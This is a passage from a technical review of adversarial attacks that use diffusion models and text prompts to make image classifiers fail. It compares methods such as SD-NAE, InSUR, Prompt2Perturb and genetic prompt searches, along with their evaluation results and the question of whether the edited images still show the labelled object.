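No independent replication of Instruct2Attack appears to have been published, nor any critique that names it. Most related attacks still search for a change that fools the classifier, but don't use an edit instruction. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces one large group of them to a method called DiffAttack, which takes no such instruction. DiffAttack works out the latent from which the diffusion model would reproduce the photograph, then changes that latent by following the classifier's gradient back through the denoising. One extra term in the loss disturbs the attention between words and image regions, and another preserves the attention that maintains the layout.

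Attacks of this kind raise the same concern about changes to the image's content. *SCA* (2024) argues that small changes to the latent often shift the image's meaning noticeably. The paper is promoting a competing method, but its concern is reasonable for any attack that makes the editor less faithful to the original photograph. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for showing such images to people, covers three diffusion-based attacks but not Instruct2Attack.

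The text prompt is optional in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026), which is the clearest sign that an image-editing attack can work without one. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier's parameters and learns from each query only whether the classifier's answer is still correct. The attack adds a moderate amount of random noise to the photograph's latent and estimates the denoised image in one step. It tries up to 50 different noises and keeps the first whose estimate fools the classifier. A local search then adjusts this noise to bring the estimate closer to the original photograph while still fooling the classifier, and a full denoising run produces the final image.

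Full denoising often undoes the effect of adversarial noise. Wang and Cullina describe promising noises that later steps "purify", much as DiffPure would. They therefore repeat the cycle with less and less noise, so that early passes make coarse changes and later passes are less likely to erase them. Instruct2Attack avoids the problem by applying α and β at every step up to the last and running the classifier only on the finished image. Wang and Cullina also report that their attack remains effective against common cleaning defences and adversarially trained classifiers. Liu and colleagues offered the same two results as signs that natural changes of scene were responsible for Instruct2Attack's success.

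## What changes when the attack optimises the text embedding?

Instruct2Attack leaves the instruction as written and uses α and β to change how strongly the instruction acts in each part of the picture. An attacker can instead change the text embedding, the vectors that represent the words. These vectors are continuous, which makes the search easy, but the resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any sentence. The label also becomes less certain. Some of these attacks start from a prompt rather than a photograph, so the main reason to believe the picture shows a fox is that the prompt contains the word "fox", and the attack may have changed the vector for that word.

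### From words to vectors

A text encoder works in two stages. It looks up a vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), known as the token embedding, and a network then combines these vectors into the text embedding. Write v_k for the vector of one token, E for the encoder, z for the starting noise and G for the generator, including its decoder. The image is

```
x' = G( z, E(v_1, …, v_k, …, v_n) )
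```

and the attacker looks for the v_k that maximises

```
L = −log p_y(x')  −  λ · R(v_k, v_k⁰)
```

Here p_y is again the classifier's probability for the original label, v_k⁰ is the token's original vector, and R measures how far the search has moved from that vector.

Every part of this chain is differentiable, so gradients can pass from the output back to the embedding. The method in *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) appends an extra token to "A photo of a" and the name of an object, starts its vector at zero, and repeats the update

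```
v ← clip( v + r · η · sign(∂L/∂v), −2.5, 2.5 )
```

where η is the step size and r is a random number between 0 and 1 that helps the search escape from local optima. If one entry of the vector is 0.40, η is 0.1, r is 0.5 and the gradient is positive, the entry becomes 0.45.

The vocabulary has only one vector per token, so the altered vector almost never matches a token. One can look up the nearest token, but the image it produces may not fool the classifier. *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (2024) avoids this mismatch by replacing each optimised vector with its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary before generating any image. The search then evaluates only vectors that convert exactly back into tokens, although those tokens may not form a sensible sentence. An attack without this step still uses an encoder and a prompt, but its result cannot be read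 as a sentence.

### Changing the vector for the object's name

In *SD-NAE*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) change the vector of the word that names the object. They start from an image that Stable Diffusion generates from a prompt such as "A high-quality image of a cat", not from a photograph. The attack then adjusts the vector for "cat" while the starting noise, the other words and all the networks stay fixed. The victim is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each run makes 20 updates with a learning rate of 0.001, so each number in the vector can move by only about 0.02 in total. Lin and colleagues say that with so few updates, the penalty can often be left out by setting λ to 0.

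From 100 random ImageNet classes, they kept the 25 for which ResNet-50 correctly classified at least 90% of plain generated images, then picked ten that they could recognise without doubt, including broccoli, gorilla, hamster and forklift. For each class, they prepared 20 starting noises whose plain image the classifier labelled correctly. They counted a run as successful if at least one image produced during it fooled the classifier and, in their own judgement, still showed the right object. Of the 200 runs, 87 (43.5%) succeeded.

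That is a low rate for an attacker who has the classifier's parameters, but unlike the rates for Instruct2Attack, it includes a human check of the label. The check is limited because the judges had designed the attack and few other ImageNet classes resemble the ten they used. A class such as red fox, which resembles ImageNet's other fox classes, would have been a harder test.

With the same set-up, a search over the whole text embedding succeeded in 20% of runs, and a search over the starting noise in 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the gradient weakens as it passes back through many denoising steps to the noise, and that changes to the whole text embedding are partly wasted on padding and other tokens that hardly affect the picture. They argue that the vector for the object's name directly controls the relevant content. If they are right, it is also the vector most likely to change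 what the picture shows. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024), a later paper whose attack optimises the same kind of vector, describes the method as manipulating the semantics of the generated image.

To show that small changes are safe, Lin and colleagues moved a class vector in a random direction, and the picture kept its meaning as long as the change was small. The attack instead follows the gradient, and a change small enough to preserve the picture's meaning in most directions may alter it in the gradient's direction.

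### Which network does the search fool?

Hu and colleagues' worry about gradients that run through the whole generator is most serious here. Leaving out the penalty R, the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

```
∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂x' · ∂x'/∂v
```

The left factor is large when a slight change in the image greatly changes the classifier's output, which is the weakness the attacker wants to find. The right factor is large when a slight change in the vector makes the generated image show something else. The search depends only on the product, so it can exploit a fragile generator as readily as a fragile classifier.

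Suppose the prompt is "a red fox" and the classifier predicts "coyote". Either the generator has drawn a red fox with slightly unusual fur and the classifier is wrong, or the altered embedding has made the generator draw a coyote and the classifier is right. Both cases can lower p_y by the same amount.

An edited photograph starts with an animal that somebody has labelled, whereas in an attack that starts from text, the label comes from the prompt. h(x') = y then holds only if the generator has drawn what the prompt describes. Attacks on generators show how easily this condition fails. *Discovering Failure Modes* optimises a token's vector by gradient, much as Lin and colleagues do, but does so to find inputs on which the text-to-image model itself fails.

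Lin and colleagues' counts are some evidence against the objection that the search mainly breaks the generator. If it did, we would expect a higher share of unnatural images during the attack. For broccoli, 8 of 100 plain images (8%) looked unnatural, compared with 24 of 400 images made during the attack (6%). However, these counts cover only one class, and a realistic picture of the wrong vegetable would not look unnatural.

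Hu and colleagues re-ran SD-NAE on all 1,000 ImageNet labels and found it much less faithful. They compared each attacked image with an unattacked counterpart generated from the same text. With ResNet-50 as the attacked model, the average LPIPS between the two was 0.457. Plain edits, such as adding snow, averaged 0.29, so SD-NAE seems to change images more, although Liu and colleagues may not have computed LPIPS the same way. The images still look good, and SD-NAE ranked first among the methods Hu and colleagues compared on CLIP-IQA, an automatic score of image quality. Its typical output is therefore an attractive but quite different picture, and neither score measures whether it still shows the right object.

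The success rates add to the suspicion. In Hu and colleagues' test, SD-NAE succeeded 47.4% of the time on average over six classifiers, five of which the attack had not used. Lin and colleagues got 43.5% on the classifier they attacked. The higher rate is unexpected because images usually fool unfamiliar classifiers less often than the one they were made for. One possible reason is that Hu and colleagues had no people to reject pictures of the wrong thing, so every good classifier that labelled such a picture correctly was counted as fooled. The full list of labels also includes many near-identical breeds and species, which makes errors easier to produce, so the higher rate alone doesn't prove that the pictures were wrong.

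### InSUR: keeping the attacked image near an unattacked twin

Hu and colleagues' own method, InSUR, presented at NeurIPS 2025, also generates images from text and does not edit a given photograph. It leaves the text embedding alone and adjusts the noisy latent between denoising steps. It belongs here because they designed it to avoid the weakness they see in SD-NAE. They define a semantically constrained adversarial example as an image x' such that

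```
x' ∈ S(Text)    and    f(x') ∈ A(Text)
```

S(Text) is the set of images that actually match the text's meaning, and A(Text) is the set of answers that conflict with it. Together they nearly match the definition of a valid failure, except that the text replaces a photograph's label. A program has access to neither set. Hu and colleagues say that S is unknown to the attack, so the method needs an indirect way of staying inside it.

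Their sampler, ResAdv-DDIM, lets the first denoising steps run without interference, so the text settles the rough composition. From an intermediate noise level onwards it chooses each noisy latent x_t by

```
x_t ← argmax  Loss( f( g(x_t) ) )
```

and then takes one ordinary denoising step. The function g is the look-ahead to a rough finished image. The sampler stops adjusting x_t once the estimated chance that the attack will fail is below 10%, or below 1% if it has made only one adjustment. The unattacked twin starts from the same intermediate latent, and ε is the largest distance allowed between the two.

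The look-ahead matters most when the images have to fool classifiers other than the one attacked. When the attacked model was a ViT-B and only errors outside the true class's broader category counted, the average success rate rose from 43.3% without look-ahead to 54.7% with one step and 60.1% with up to four. The time per image rose from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds. Success on the attacked model was close to 100% with or without look-ahead.

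InSUR also includes guidance masking, which weakens the text's influence near the edges of the picture:

```
ẽ = (1 − M) · e(without text)  +  M · e(with text)
```

The attack optimises α and β but not M, which is a setting that varies across the image. Diffusion models tend to draw dull, uniform backgrounds when a prompt names only an object. A low M at the edges makes the background more varied, which gives the attack more variation to use. Turning the text off at the edges raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% at ε = 2, but at ε = 4 the rate was 75.9% either way.

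Hu and colleagues made six images for each ImageNet label. The success rates below are averages over the six classifiers, and they count only cases in which the classifier correctly labelled the unattacked version of the image. The column headings name the model the attacker used. MI-FGSM adds noise to the finished image, and AdvDiff and VENOM are other attacks based on diffusion models.

| Method | Success, ResNet-50 (%) | Success, ViT-B (%) | Success, ConvNeXt (%) | LPIPS from twin, ResNet-50 |
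|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 41.5 | 42.4 | 44.9 | 0.201 |
| AdvDiff | 4.9 | 30.3 | 44.4 | 0.046 |
| VENOM | 34.4 | 40.6 | 44.6 | 0.023 |
| SD-NAE | 47.4 | 51.7 | 67.3 | 0.457 |
| InSUR | 62.0 | 69.7 | 75.8 | 0.031 |

InSUR fools more classifiers than SD-NAE while changing the picture much less, but it does not always outperform other attacks. When Hu and colleagues counted only errors outside a broader category and strengthened the attacks on ResNet-50 with image warping, MI-FGSM noise had a success rate of 63.7%, compared with 57.4% for InSUR, though the noise altered the images far more.

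The objection still partly applies, because gradients run through up to four steps of the generator. The limit ε protects the label. At an LPIPS of about 0.03, the attacked image is nearly the same as its twin, so if the twin shows a castle, the attacked image almost certainly does too. The evaluation takes the classifier's correct answer as evidence that the twin shows a castle, which is reasonable for most labels. But the prompt now contributes little to the error. It determines the starting image, which the classifier gets right, but doesn't describe the later change that causes the mistake. Hu and colleagues point to changes that can be described afterwards, such as fog in front of a castle or different lighting on a jellyfish, but nobody has tested whether fog or lighting alone would produce the same errors.

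### Attacks on medical scans

In *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, Medghalchi, Heidari and colleagues (2025) start from a real breast ultrasound scan. They object to using Instruct2Attack's approach in medicine because editing a scan's content can make it unrealistic. Their prompt has the form "ultrasound image of malignant tumor in breast" and never changes. Although they describe the method as updating the text embeddings directly, their algorithm adjusts the text encoder's parameters, starting afresh for each scan, and keeps Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoiser and the classifier fixed. As the encoder changes, it gradually stops giving the prompt its usual meaning.

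In each of 500 rounds, the program adds a little noise w to the scan's latent z, predicts the noise once under the current text embedding, and subtracts the prediction ŵ. A line of algebra shows how much room this leaves:

```
ẑ = z + √( (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t ) · (w − ŵ)
```

The new latent is the old one plus a scaled prediction error. Medghalchi and colleagues use only the 50 lowest noise levels, where ᾱ_t is close to 1. If ᾱ_t is 0.95, the scaling factor is about 0.23. The text embedding can therefore affect the scan only by making the denoiser's noise prediction slightly wrong. The attack is in effect a search for a small change to the latent, and it uses the encoder to choose that change indirectly.

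The program keeps the image closest to the original. The attack's success rates, on scans that the classifier had labelled correctly, were:

| Dataset | DenseNet121 (%) | ResNet34 (%) | SqueezeNet1.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI (780 images) | 98 | 97 | 96 |
| BUS-BRA (1,875) | 94 | 93 | 74 |
| UDIAT (163) | 86 | 97 | 76 |

Diff-PGD, a diffusion-based attack that doesn't use text, fooled DenseNet121 and ResNet34 every time, but it changed the images more than Prompt2Perturb did (LPIPS of 0.27 to 0.31, compared with 0.11 to 0.15). The comparison with noise attacks is less reliable because the settings for PGD were probably unsuitable. PGD repeats FGSM's single noise step at a smaller size and is normally much stronger, but on DenseNet121 and the BUSI scans it succeeded only 57% of the time with 200 steps, while FGSM succeeded 88% of the time.

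Medghalchi and colleagues report how similar the edited scans are to the originals, but their tables include no readings by clinicians. This is a serious gap because they chose low noise levels partly for their effect on edges, textures and fine structures. They compare such changes to the effect of different scanner settings, but a doctor may also rely on the edge of a lump to judge whether it is malignant.

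Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) provide that check for a very similar attack in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*. They inserted a learnable token into the prompt "chest X-ray image of … pathology" and trained the text encoder, keeping Stable Diffusion and the classifier fixed. They measured the AUROC of three classifiers, which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, DenseNet fell from 0.79 to 0.39, ResNet from 0.76 to 0.56 and EfficientNet from 0.68 to 0.40. In a test with many diseases at once, all three fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

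A clinician gave the attacked X-rays the same reading as before in 95.9% of cases in the atelectasis test and in 73.8% in the test with many diseases. In the atelectasis test, the 4.1% of readings that changed can't account for the fall from 0.79 to 0.39, so most of that fall very probably consists of valid failures. About one reading in four changed in the test with many diseases, so its result is less clear. Perhaps a reader who must judge several diseases has more chances to change an opinion.

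Pal and colleagues call the clinical check initial and want more radiologists and a measure of their agreement. It would also help to have the same clinician read unaltered X-rays twice, since doctors don't always read the same image the same way. Neither medical paper's tables include a pass-through control, in which images are encoded and decoded without an attack. Stable Diffusion learned mainly from ordinary pictures, so its encoder and decoder alone might reduce a classifier's performance on scans. Blurring and JPEG compression restored little of the classifiers' performance, but they did little against the noise attacks either, so these results don't help identify what kind of change the attack makes.

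### Holding the object or the text fixed

*ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) uses a mask to keep the label correct. One model outlines the labelled object, another writes a caption, and an inpainting model redraws everything outside the outline. In the adversarial version, the attacker adjusts both the noisy latent and the text embedding to maximise the classifier's loss, with no limit on how much the background may change.

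The test set came from 30,000 ImageNet photographs that a group of seven classifiers mostly got right. Removing images with poor masks or no clear boundary between object and background (the mountain may be part of what makes a tent a "mountain tent") left 5,505 images from 582 classes. Backgrounds described in words lowered the classifiers' performance by 13.64% on average compared with a baseline method, and the adversarial backgrounds lowered it by 68.71%. As with Instruct2Attack, the search causes most of the damage. It is unclear how much of it comes from optimising the text embedding, because the attack changes the latent at the same time.

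A mask can preserve the fox, but the search can still add a wolf behind it. The classifier may then predict "timber wolf" with some justification, since ImageNet allows one label per image. An unrestricted search is rewarded for adding a second object like this, so even masked images need to be checked by a person.

Unlike SD-NAE, *SCA* keeps the text embedding fixed. A multimodal language model writes a detailed caption of the photograph, which guides the denoising throughout the attack. An inversion step records the noise needed at each denoising step to reproduce the photograph. The attack then changes only the starting latent, within a limit, and reuses the recorded noise. In one example, the main differences from the original are the lettering on a coffee cup and the pattern in the coffee. Older latent attacks were worse at preserving the content, and one removed the woman from a picture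 of a woman on a sled with a man beside her.

The design assumes that a stable text embedding helps to preserve meaning. SD-NAE's images differ greatly from their unattacked counterparts, which fits that assumption. The atelectasis results don't fit it, because Pal and colleagues altered the text embedding freely and the clinician's reading rarely changed. The results probably differ because the two methods keep different amounts of an original image. Pal and colleagues add noise to a real X-ray and remove it in one step, while SD-NAE generates the whole picture from random noise, so a small shift in a word's vector can grow over 20 denoising steps. The recorded noise in *SCA* may therefore help to preserve the photograph as much as the fixed caption does.

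Nobody appears to have published an embedding attack on a current editor such as Qwen-Image-Edit or FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, and Pal and colleagues were still using Stable Diffusion in August 2026. The weights of both editors are public, so an attacker could compute the gradients. OpenAI and Google have not released the weights of GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana 2, so outsiders can steer those editors by text only through written prompts.

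## Can a search over ordinary words find failures?

Attacks on closed editors have to search over words. Such searches find prompts whose images usually fool a classifier, and some of the findings also hold for ordinary photographs. But most of these experiments generate a new image from text instead of editing a given one, so the label again comes from the prompt.

There is no gradient from "sunny" to "foggy", so the only way to compare the two words is to generate images with each and run the classifier on them. The number of possible sentences also grows quickly with the number of blanks. A sentence with seven blanks and eight candidate words for each has 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, versions.

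### A genetic search over sentences

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) searched over ordinary words with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, recombines the better ones and drops the worse ones. Every candidate follows the same template, which fixes the animal's name and leaves blanks for the number of animals, their colour, appearance and gesture, the background, the weather and the viewing angle. The weather blank, for example, takes one of eight words: sunny, rainy, cloudy, snowy, windy, foggy, stormy or humid.

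Each prompt p gets a fitness score:

```
F(p) = ASR(p) + 0.1 · SEM(p)
```

ASR(p) is the share of the pictures generated from p that the classifier gets wrong. SEM(p) is CLIP's similarity score between the picture and a plain phrase such as "a photo of a cat", and is meant to keep the cat in the picture.

Here is one generation on two short prompts, with invented scores and eight pictures for each prompt:

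```
A  "a green cat is sitting on a foggy day"
   4 of 8 wrong, CLIP 0.24     F = 0.50 + 0.024 = 0.524
B  "a white cat is stretching on a sunny day"
   2 of 8 wrong, CLIP 0.28     F = 0.25 + 0.028 = 0.278
```

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness, so the program picks A with probability 0.524 / 0.802, or 65%, and B with 35%. In the crossover, a child takes each word from either parent at random. One possible child is "a green cat is stretching on a foggy day". Each word then has a 1% chance of mutating into another word for the same blank, so "foggy" might become "humid". The generator draws eight pictures from the resulting sentence. If the classifier gets six of them wrong and the CLIP score is 0.22, the child's fitness is 0.772. The program again selects at random, weighted by fitness, to decide which sentences survive into the next generation.

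Zhu and colleagues added a step that shrinks the vocabulary. In each generation, the program picks two words at random from the prompt with the lowest fitness and deletes them from the lists. Here that prompt would be B, and the deleted words might be "white" and "sunny". The step is crude, because it could also delete "stretching", which had just helped the child. It still reduced the number of queries needed to reach a 70% success rate from 201 to 127. DALL·E 3 images cost $0.12 each, so scoring one prompt on eight pictures costs about a dollar, and a run of eight generations with 20 prompts each costs about $150.

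### How often the pictures fooled the classifier

The main experiment used the commercial generator Midjourney, ten kinds of animal and a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. For each animal, Zhu and colleagues generated eight pictures from each of the search's final 20 prompts. They compared these with pictures from plain prompts, randomly filled templates and combinatorial testing, which spreads the prompts evenly over the possible combinations of words.

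| Pictures the classifier got wrong (%) | Plain prompt | Random words | Even coverage | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten animals | 4.1 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 84.7 |
| Dog | 29.2 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 89.4 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 77.2 |
| Average, classifier fine-tuned on the ten animals | 1.0 | 29.3 | 31.5 | 85.7 |

The high error rate for plain dogs may come from ImageNet's uneven categories, since ImageNet splits dogs into 118 kinds. The high error rate disappeared when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on a balanced set of the ten animals.

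In Instruct2Attack, adding the requested snow lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only about three points, and the search over guidance caused nearly all of the total loss. Words have a much larger effect here, where random words alone raised the error rate by 32 points, about 40% of the total rise. But a random template combines seven changes, some of them very odd, so this is a harsher test than adding snow to a photograph.

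### The recurring words

Some words were much more common than others in the most successful prompts. Zhu and colleagues looked at 198 misclassified pictures whose prompts succeeded more than 87.5% of the time. "Green" appeared in the prompts for 61.0% of these pictures, "stretching" in 53.3%, "two" in 50.5%, "foggy" in 46.3%, "wearing clothes" in 38.1%, and "humid" and "wearing a pair of glasses" in 35.5% each.

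A word can rank high in these counts without confusing the classifier. The final prompts of a genetic search share ancestors, so a useless word can spread by sitting next to a useful one. "Humid" is probably such a word, since humidity is hard to see in a picture. To check the words, Zhu and colleagues wrote 12 new prompts that combined several of them, such as "an image of dog wearing clothes on a foggy day". The classifier got 72.9% of the resulting 48 pictures wrong, compared with 29.3% for random words. Combinations of the words therefore also work in new prompts, but this test doesn't show which words matter, as testing them one at a time would have.

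The better evidence comes from images found online rather than generated for the test. Because the attack produces phrases, Zhu and colleagues could search Google for them, using phrases such as "A cat is stretching" and "A horse in a foggy day", and run the classifier on 50 of the results. It misclassified 42.0% of them, compared with 14.0% of 50 results for randomly chosen words. With samples this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 to 45 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

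The prompts also worked on other generators. Those optimised with Midjourney had a success rate of 93% on Midjourney and between 63% and 90% on six other generators. The lowest rate was on DALL·E 3, which also had the lowest rate for prompts optimised with Stable Diffusion (53%). A quirk of one generator therefore can't explain most of the errors.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the animal words on a classifier that sorts faces by race, and its error rate rose from 25.0% with random words to 53.3%. This result is weaker evidence because the "correct" race is whatever the prompt requested, and people may disagree about the face the generator drew.

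### Is the animal still there?

Zhu and colleagues ran the search with and without the CLIP term, then asked ten volunteers to rate 50 pictures from each version, from 1 to 10, for how strongly the requested animal was present. The average rating was 8.1 with the term and 3.3 without it. So without the term, many of the "successes" were probably pictures in which people could hardly make out the animal, and the classifier had good reason to give another answer.

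The CLIP term makes a surprisingly large difference. With eight pictures per prompt, one more wrong answer adds 0.125 to the fitness, while the whole CLIP term can add at most 0.1. Raising the similarity from 0.22 to 0.28 adds only 0.006, which hardly changes a prompt's chance of survival. The two versions may have ended up with different words partly by chance, in which case a repeat might give a smaller gap. Even with an average of 8.1, some pictures may have no clear animal in them.

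The results on other classifiers raise the same doubt. Pictures made to fool the ResNet fooled it 97% of the time and eleven other classifiers between 86% and 92% of the time. When the search attacked an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, nine of the eleven others did worse on the pictures than the ConvNeXt-L itself. By contrast, Instruct2Attack's images lost about two-thirds of their effect when tested on another undefended classifier. Zhu and colleagues present the nearly complete transfer as a strength, and it does suggest that the cause is something visible in the picture. But all twelve classifiers would also "fail" on a picture that doesn't show the animal. The volunteers' ratings make this unlikely to be the main cause, although they rated pictures from runs that stopped once the success rate passed 70%.

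### Is a green cat in glasses a plausible test?

Most people would call a green cat in glasses a cat, so "cat" is still the correct label. If a classifier labels the image "frog", the mistake suggests that it relies too much on colour.

However, a valid failure also has to look plausible, and a green cat doesn't. Some people might even call it a toy or a cartoon. The recurring words vary a lot in how plausible they are. Cats stretch, horses stand in fog, and owners put clothes and glasses on their dogs for photographs. Green, the most common word, is plausible for a butterfly or a spider but hardly for a horse. The 84.7% therefore can't tell us how often the classifier would fail in use. The 42.0% on web pictures is a closer estimate, although it applies only to the conditions that Zhu and colleagues searched for.

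The attacker writes the word lists, so one could easily restrict each animal to its real colours and run the search again. If the success rate stayed near 85%, the objection would be much weaker.

### Testing every combination on a list

Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, start from such a list. Experts first write down the conditions in which the classifier has to work, and their method, PromptAttack, then searches for combinations of these conditions on which the classifier fails. For minivans, the list covered viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Testing them all, with 16 pictures each from Stable Diffusion, would take almost 300,000 pictures. Metzen and colleagues instead tested 1,230 combinations, chosen so that every combination of values for any three of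 the five properties occurs at least once.

They define a systematic error by comparing two risks for a subgroup z:

```
R(z) = R_f(z) − R_B(z)
```

R_f is the classifier's expected loss on the subgroup, and R_B is the loss that remains even for an ideal classifier, because some pictures are ambiguous. Computing R_B would require the true labels, so Metzen and colleagues choose combinations for which it should be close to zero and leave it out. They estimate R_f by the median over the 16 pictures, which a few failed drawings can't change much. They raise the weight of the word "minivan" in the prompt to 1.5 so that the generator draws a minivan more reliably.

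ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures generated from the prompt "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest" as "snowplow". Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowy forests and orange paint are more common in pictures of snowplows, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plough is missing. Changing just one property didn't mislead the model, so a test that makes one change at a time, such as "make it in snow", would have missed this failure.

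Two checks suggest that the pictures really showed minivans. An older network, VGG16, labelled 25% of the pictures from the same prompt "snowplow" and ConvNeXt-B only 1%, which is hard to explain if a quarter of the pictures showed snowplows. Metzen and colleagues also found 16 matching images in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web pictures, and filtered them by hand. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of them "snowplow". ConvNeXt-B got six wrong, even though it had almost never failed on the generated pictures. Sixteen images are too few to say why, but a good score on generated pictures doesn't guarantee a good score on real ones.

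The same search over descriptions of people exposed an offensive error in one classifier, which labelled up to 25% of the generated pictures of old African men with long hair "ape". Here too, the method can raise a false alarm if most of the pictures for a prompt don't show what it describes. Metzen and colleagues say there is no reliable way to notice this without a person checking.

Combinatorial testing did no better than random words when Zhu and colleagues used it as a baseline. That was to be expected, because they averaged over all of its prompts. PromptAttack uses the method's even coverage of word combinations to find the few worst ones and reports those.

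### Turning gradients into word choices

An attacker who has the generator's parameters can still get some help from gradients. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, present a method called DPO-Diff that lets the search blend words for a while and choose between them later. Each blank gets a mixture of the vectors e_i of its candidate words:

```
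ẽ = Σ π_i · e_i       with  π = softmax( log a + g )
```

The a_i are adjustable weights, and g is random noise that favours a different word on each draw. One draw might be 20% "sunny", 50% "foggy" and 30% "snowy". This mixture has a gradient, even though it corresponds to no sentence, so the program can raise the weight of any word that helps the attack. After 20 updates, it draws whole words according to the weights and uses the resulting sentences as the starting population of a genetic search.

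Following the gradient through all 50 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion would take about 750 gigabytes of memory. DPO-Diff follows it through a single step and estimates the finished image from that step, much like the look-ahead in InSUR. In tests on 30 prompts, gradient search alone did better than genetic search when few evaluations were allowed, but it soon stopped improving. Combining the two worked best.

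DPO-Diff attacks the image generator, not a classifier. It replaces words in a user's prompt with synonyms until the picture no longer matches the original request. Human judges counted 44% of its attempts on Stable Diffusion as successes, after rejecting those in which the new words had changed the meaning. One could aim the method at a classifier by maximising −log p_y. But the 44% suggests that such a search can also find synonyms that fool the generator instead of the classifier, even when it uses only readable words.

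### From generated pictures to edited photographs

A genetic search needs only a way to turn text into a picture and a classifier to test it on, so an instruction-guided editor could replace the generator. The attacker could then exclude photographs that the classifier gets wrong before the edit. The editor could easily change weather, background and clothing, but the number of animals, their gestures and the viewing angle would be harder because it would have to redraw the animal and might change its species.

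The fitness measure could also improve if the attacker applied one instruction to a hundred photographs of foxes and counted the errors, instead of drawing eight pictures from one prompt. An instruction that causes errors on most of the photographs would be evidence that the classifier has trouble with foxes in fog in general, rather than with one unlucky picture. The success rates from generated pictures would not apply to edited photographs, though, since an editor keeps much of the original, which probably makes the classifier's task easier.

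### Language models that revise their own wording

A fixed list limits the search to words someone chose in advance. A language model can propose others and use the result of one attempt to write the next. GPT-4 had no such feedback in Instruct2Attack. Newer systems use such feedback, but for purposes other than fooling a classifier with an edited photograph.

The simplest of these searches, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), uses only the classifier's score for a chosen class. Two language-model agents look for the description that gives that class the highest score, to find out what the classifier has learned. After each picture, the program compares the score with a running average of earlier scores and tells the agents whether it went up, stayed flat or went down, with a hint about whether the next change should be large or small. One agent uses this feedback to critique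 the prompt, and the other rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words. The agents also receive the best prompts so far, because without them the search tended to wander or get stuck. Turning UNBOX into an attack would take more than reversing the goal, because the easiest way to get a low score for "red fox" is to leave out the fox.

Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, use a method closer to image editing. Their agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can write edit instructions, generate new pictures and read the vision model's scores. It proposes a visual attribute that the model may rely on, designs experiments and reaches a conclusion, which it must then test on new pictures with and without the attribute. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the agent starts another round, up to ten in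 total. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds.

To measure the agent's accuracy, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known biases, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. The agent's descriptions became more accurate over the rounds. In five extra models that required two attributes at once, the agent identified both in 80% of cases, while a version without the self-check never did. On real models, it reported that CLIP relies on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. These findings involve lower scores rather than wrong labels, so they aren't attacks. But the agent tested each description by using it to predict the model's behaviour on new pictures, and Zhu and colleagues did not test their word counts this way.

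The third system, AuditDM, from *Differences That Matter* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), learns in advance how to find failures. A language model that can see the photograph writes commands for the editor FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, captions for an image generator and new questions about the picture. Reinforcement learning rewards it whenever the target model's answer differs from the consensus of a group of other models. After training, it needs only one attempt per picture. In 20,000 attempts against PaliGemma2-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, 91.1% exposed an error, compared with 21.4% before training. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the correct answers, and people checked the cases where the two disagreed. Because the task was answering questions, many of them newly written, the 91.1% is weak evidence of how often edits alone would fool a classifier.

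The reward itself would be useful for attacks on classifiers because it removes the usual incentive to change the true label. If an edit turns the fox into a wolf and every model classifies it as a wolf, the attacker gains nothing. But the attacker also gains nothing from a mistake that all the models share, and a rule of this kind would discard most of Zhu and colleagues' pictures, whether or not they still show the animal.

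## Which described changes to objects and scenes make classifiers fail?

Even when researchers edit photographs without searching for edits that cause failures, classifiers lose accuracy, usually between a few points and about thirty. Among the changes described in words, turning a photograph into a drawing or painting causes the largest losses. Changing the background or weather usually causes smaller losses, but how much smaller is uncertain. For classifiers of the same type, weather edits can lower accuracy by about two points with one editor and more than fifteen with another.

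### LANCE, followed through one photograph

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) built a program that edits a photograph by changing one part of its caption. In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 correctly classifies a photograph labeled "dog sled".

First, the captioning model BLIP-2, which Liu and colleagues also used for Instruct2Attack, describes the photograph in at least 20 words. A language model then changes one thing in the caption. Prabhu and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on about 600 caption edits written by GPT-3.5. It makes five kinds of edit, which change the subject ("husky" becomes "schnauzer" in the dog sled caption), an object (a wooden table becomes a marble one), the background or weather, an adjective, or the domain (a photo becomes a painting or a sculpture).

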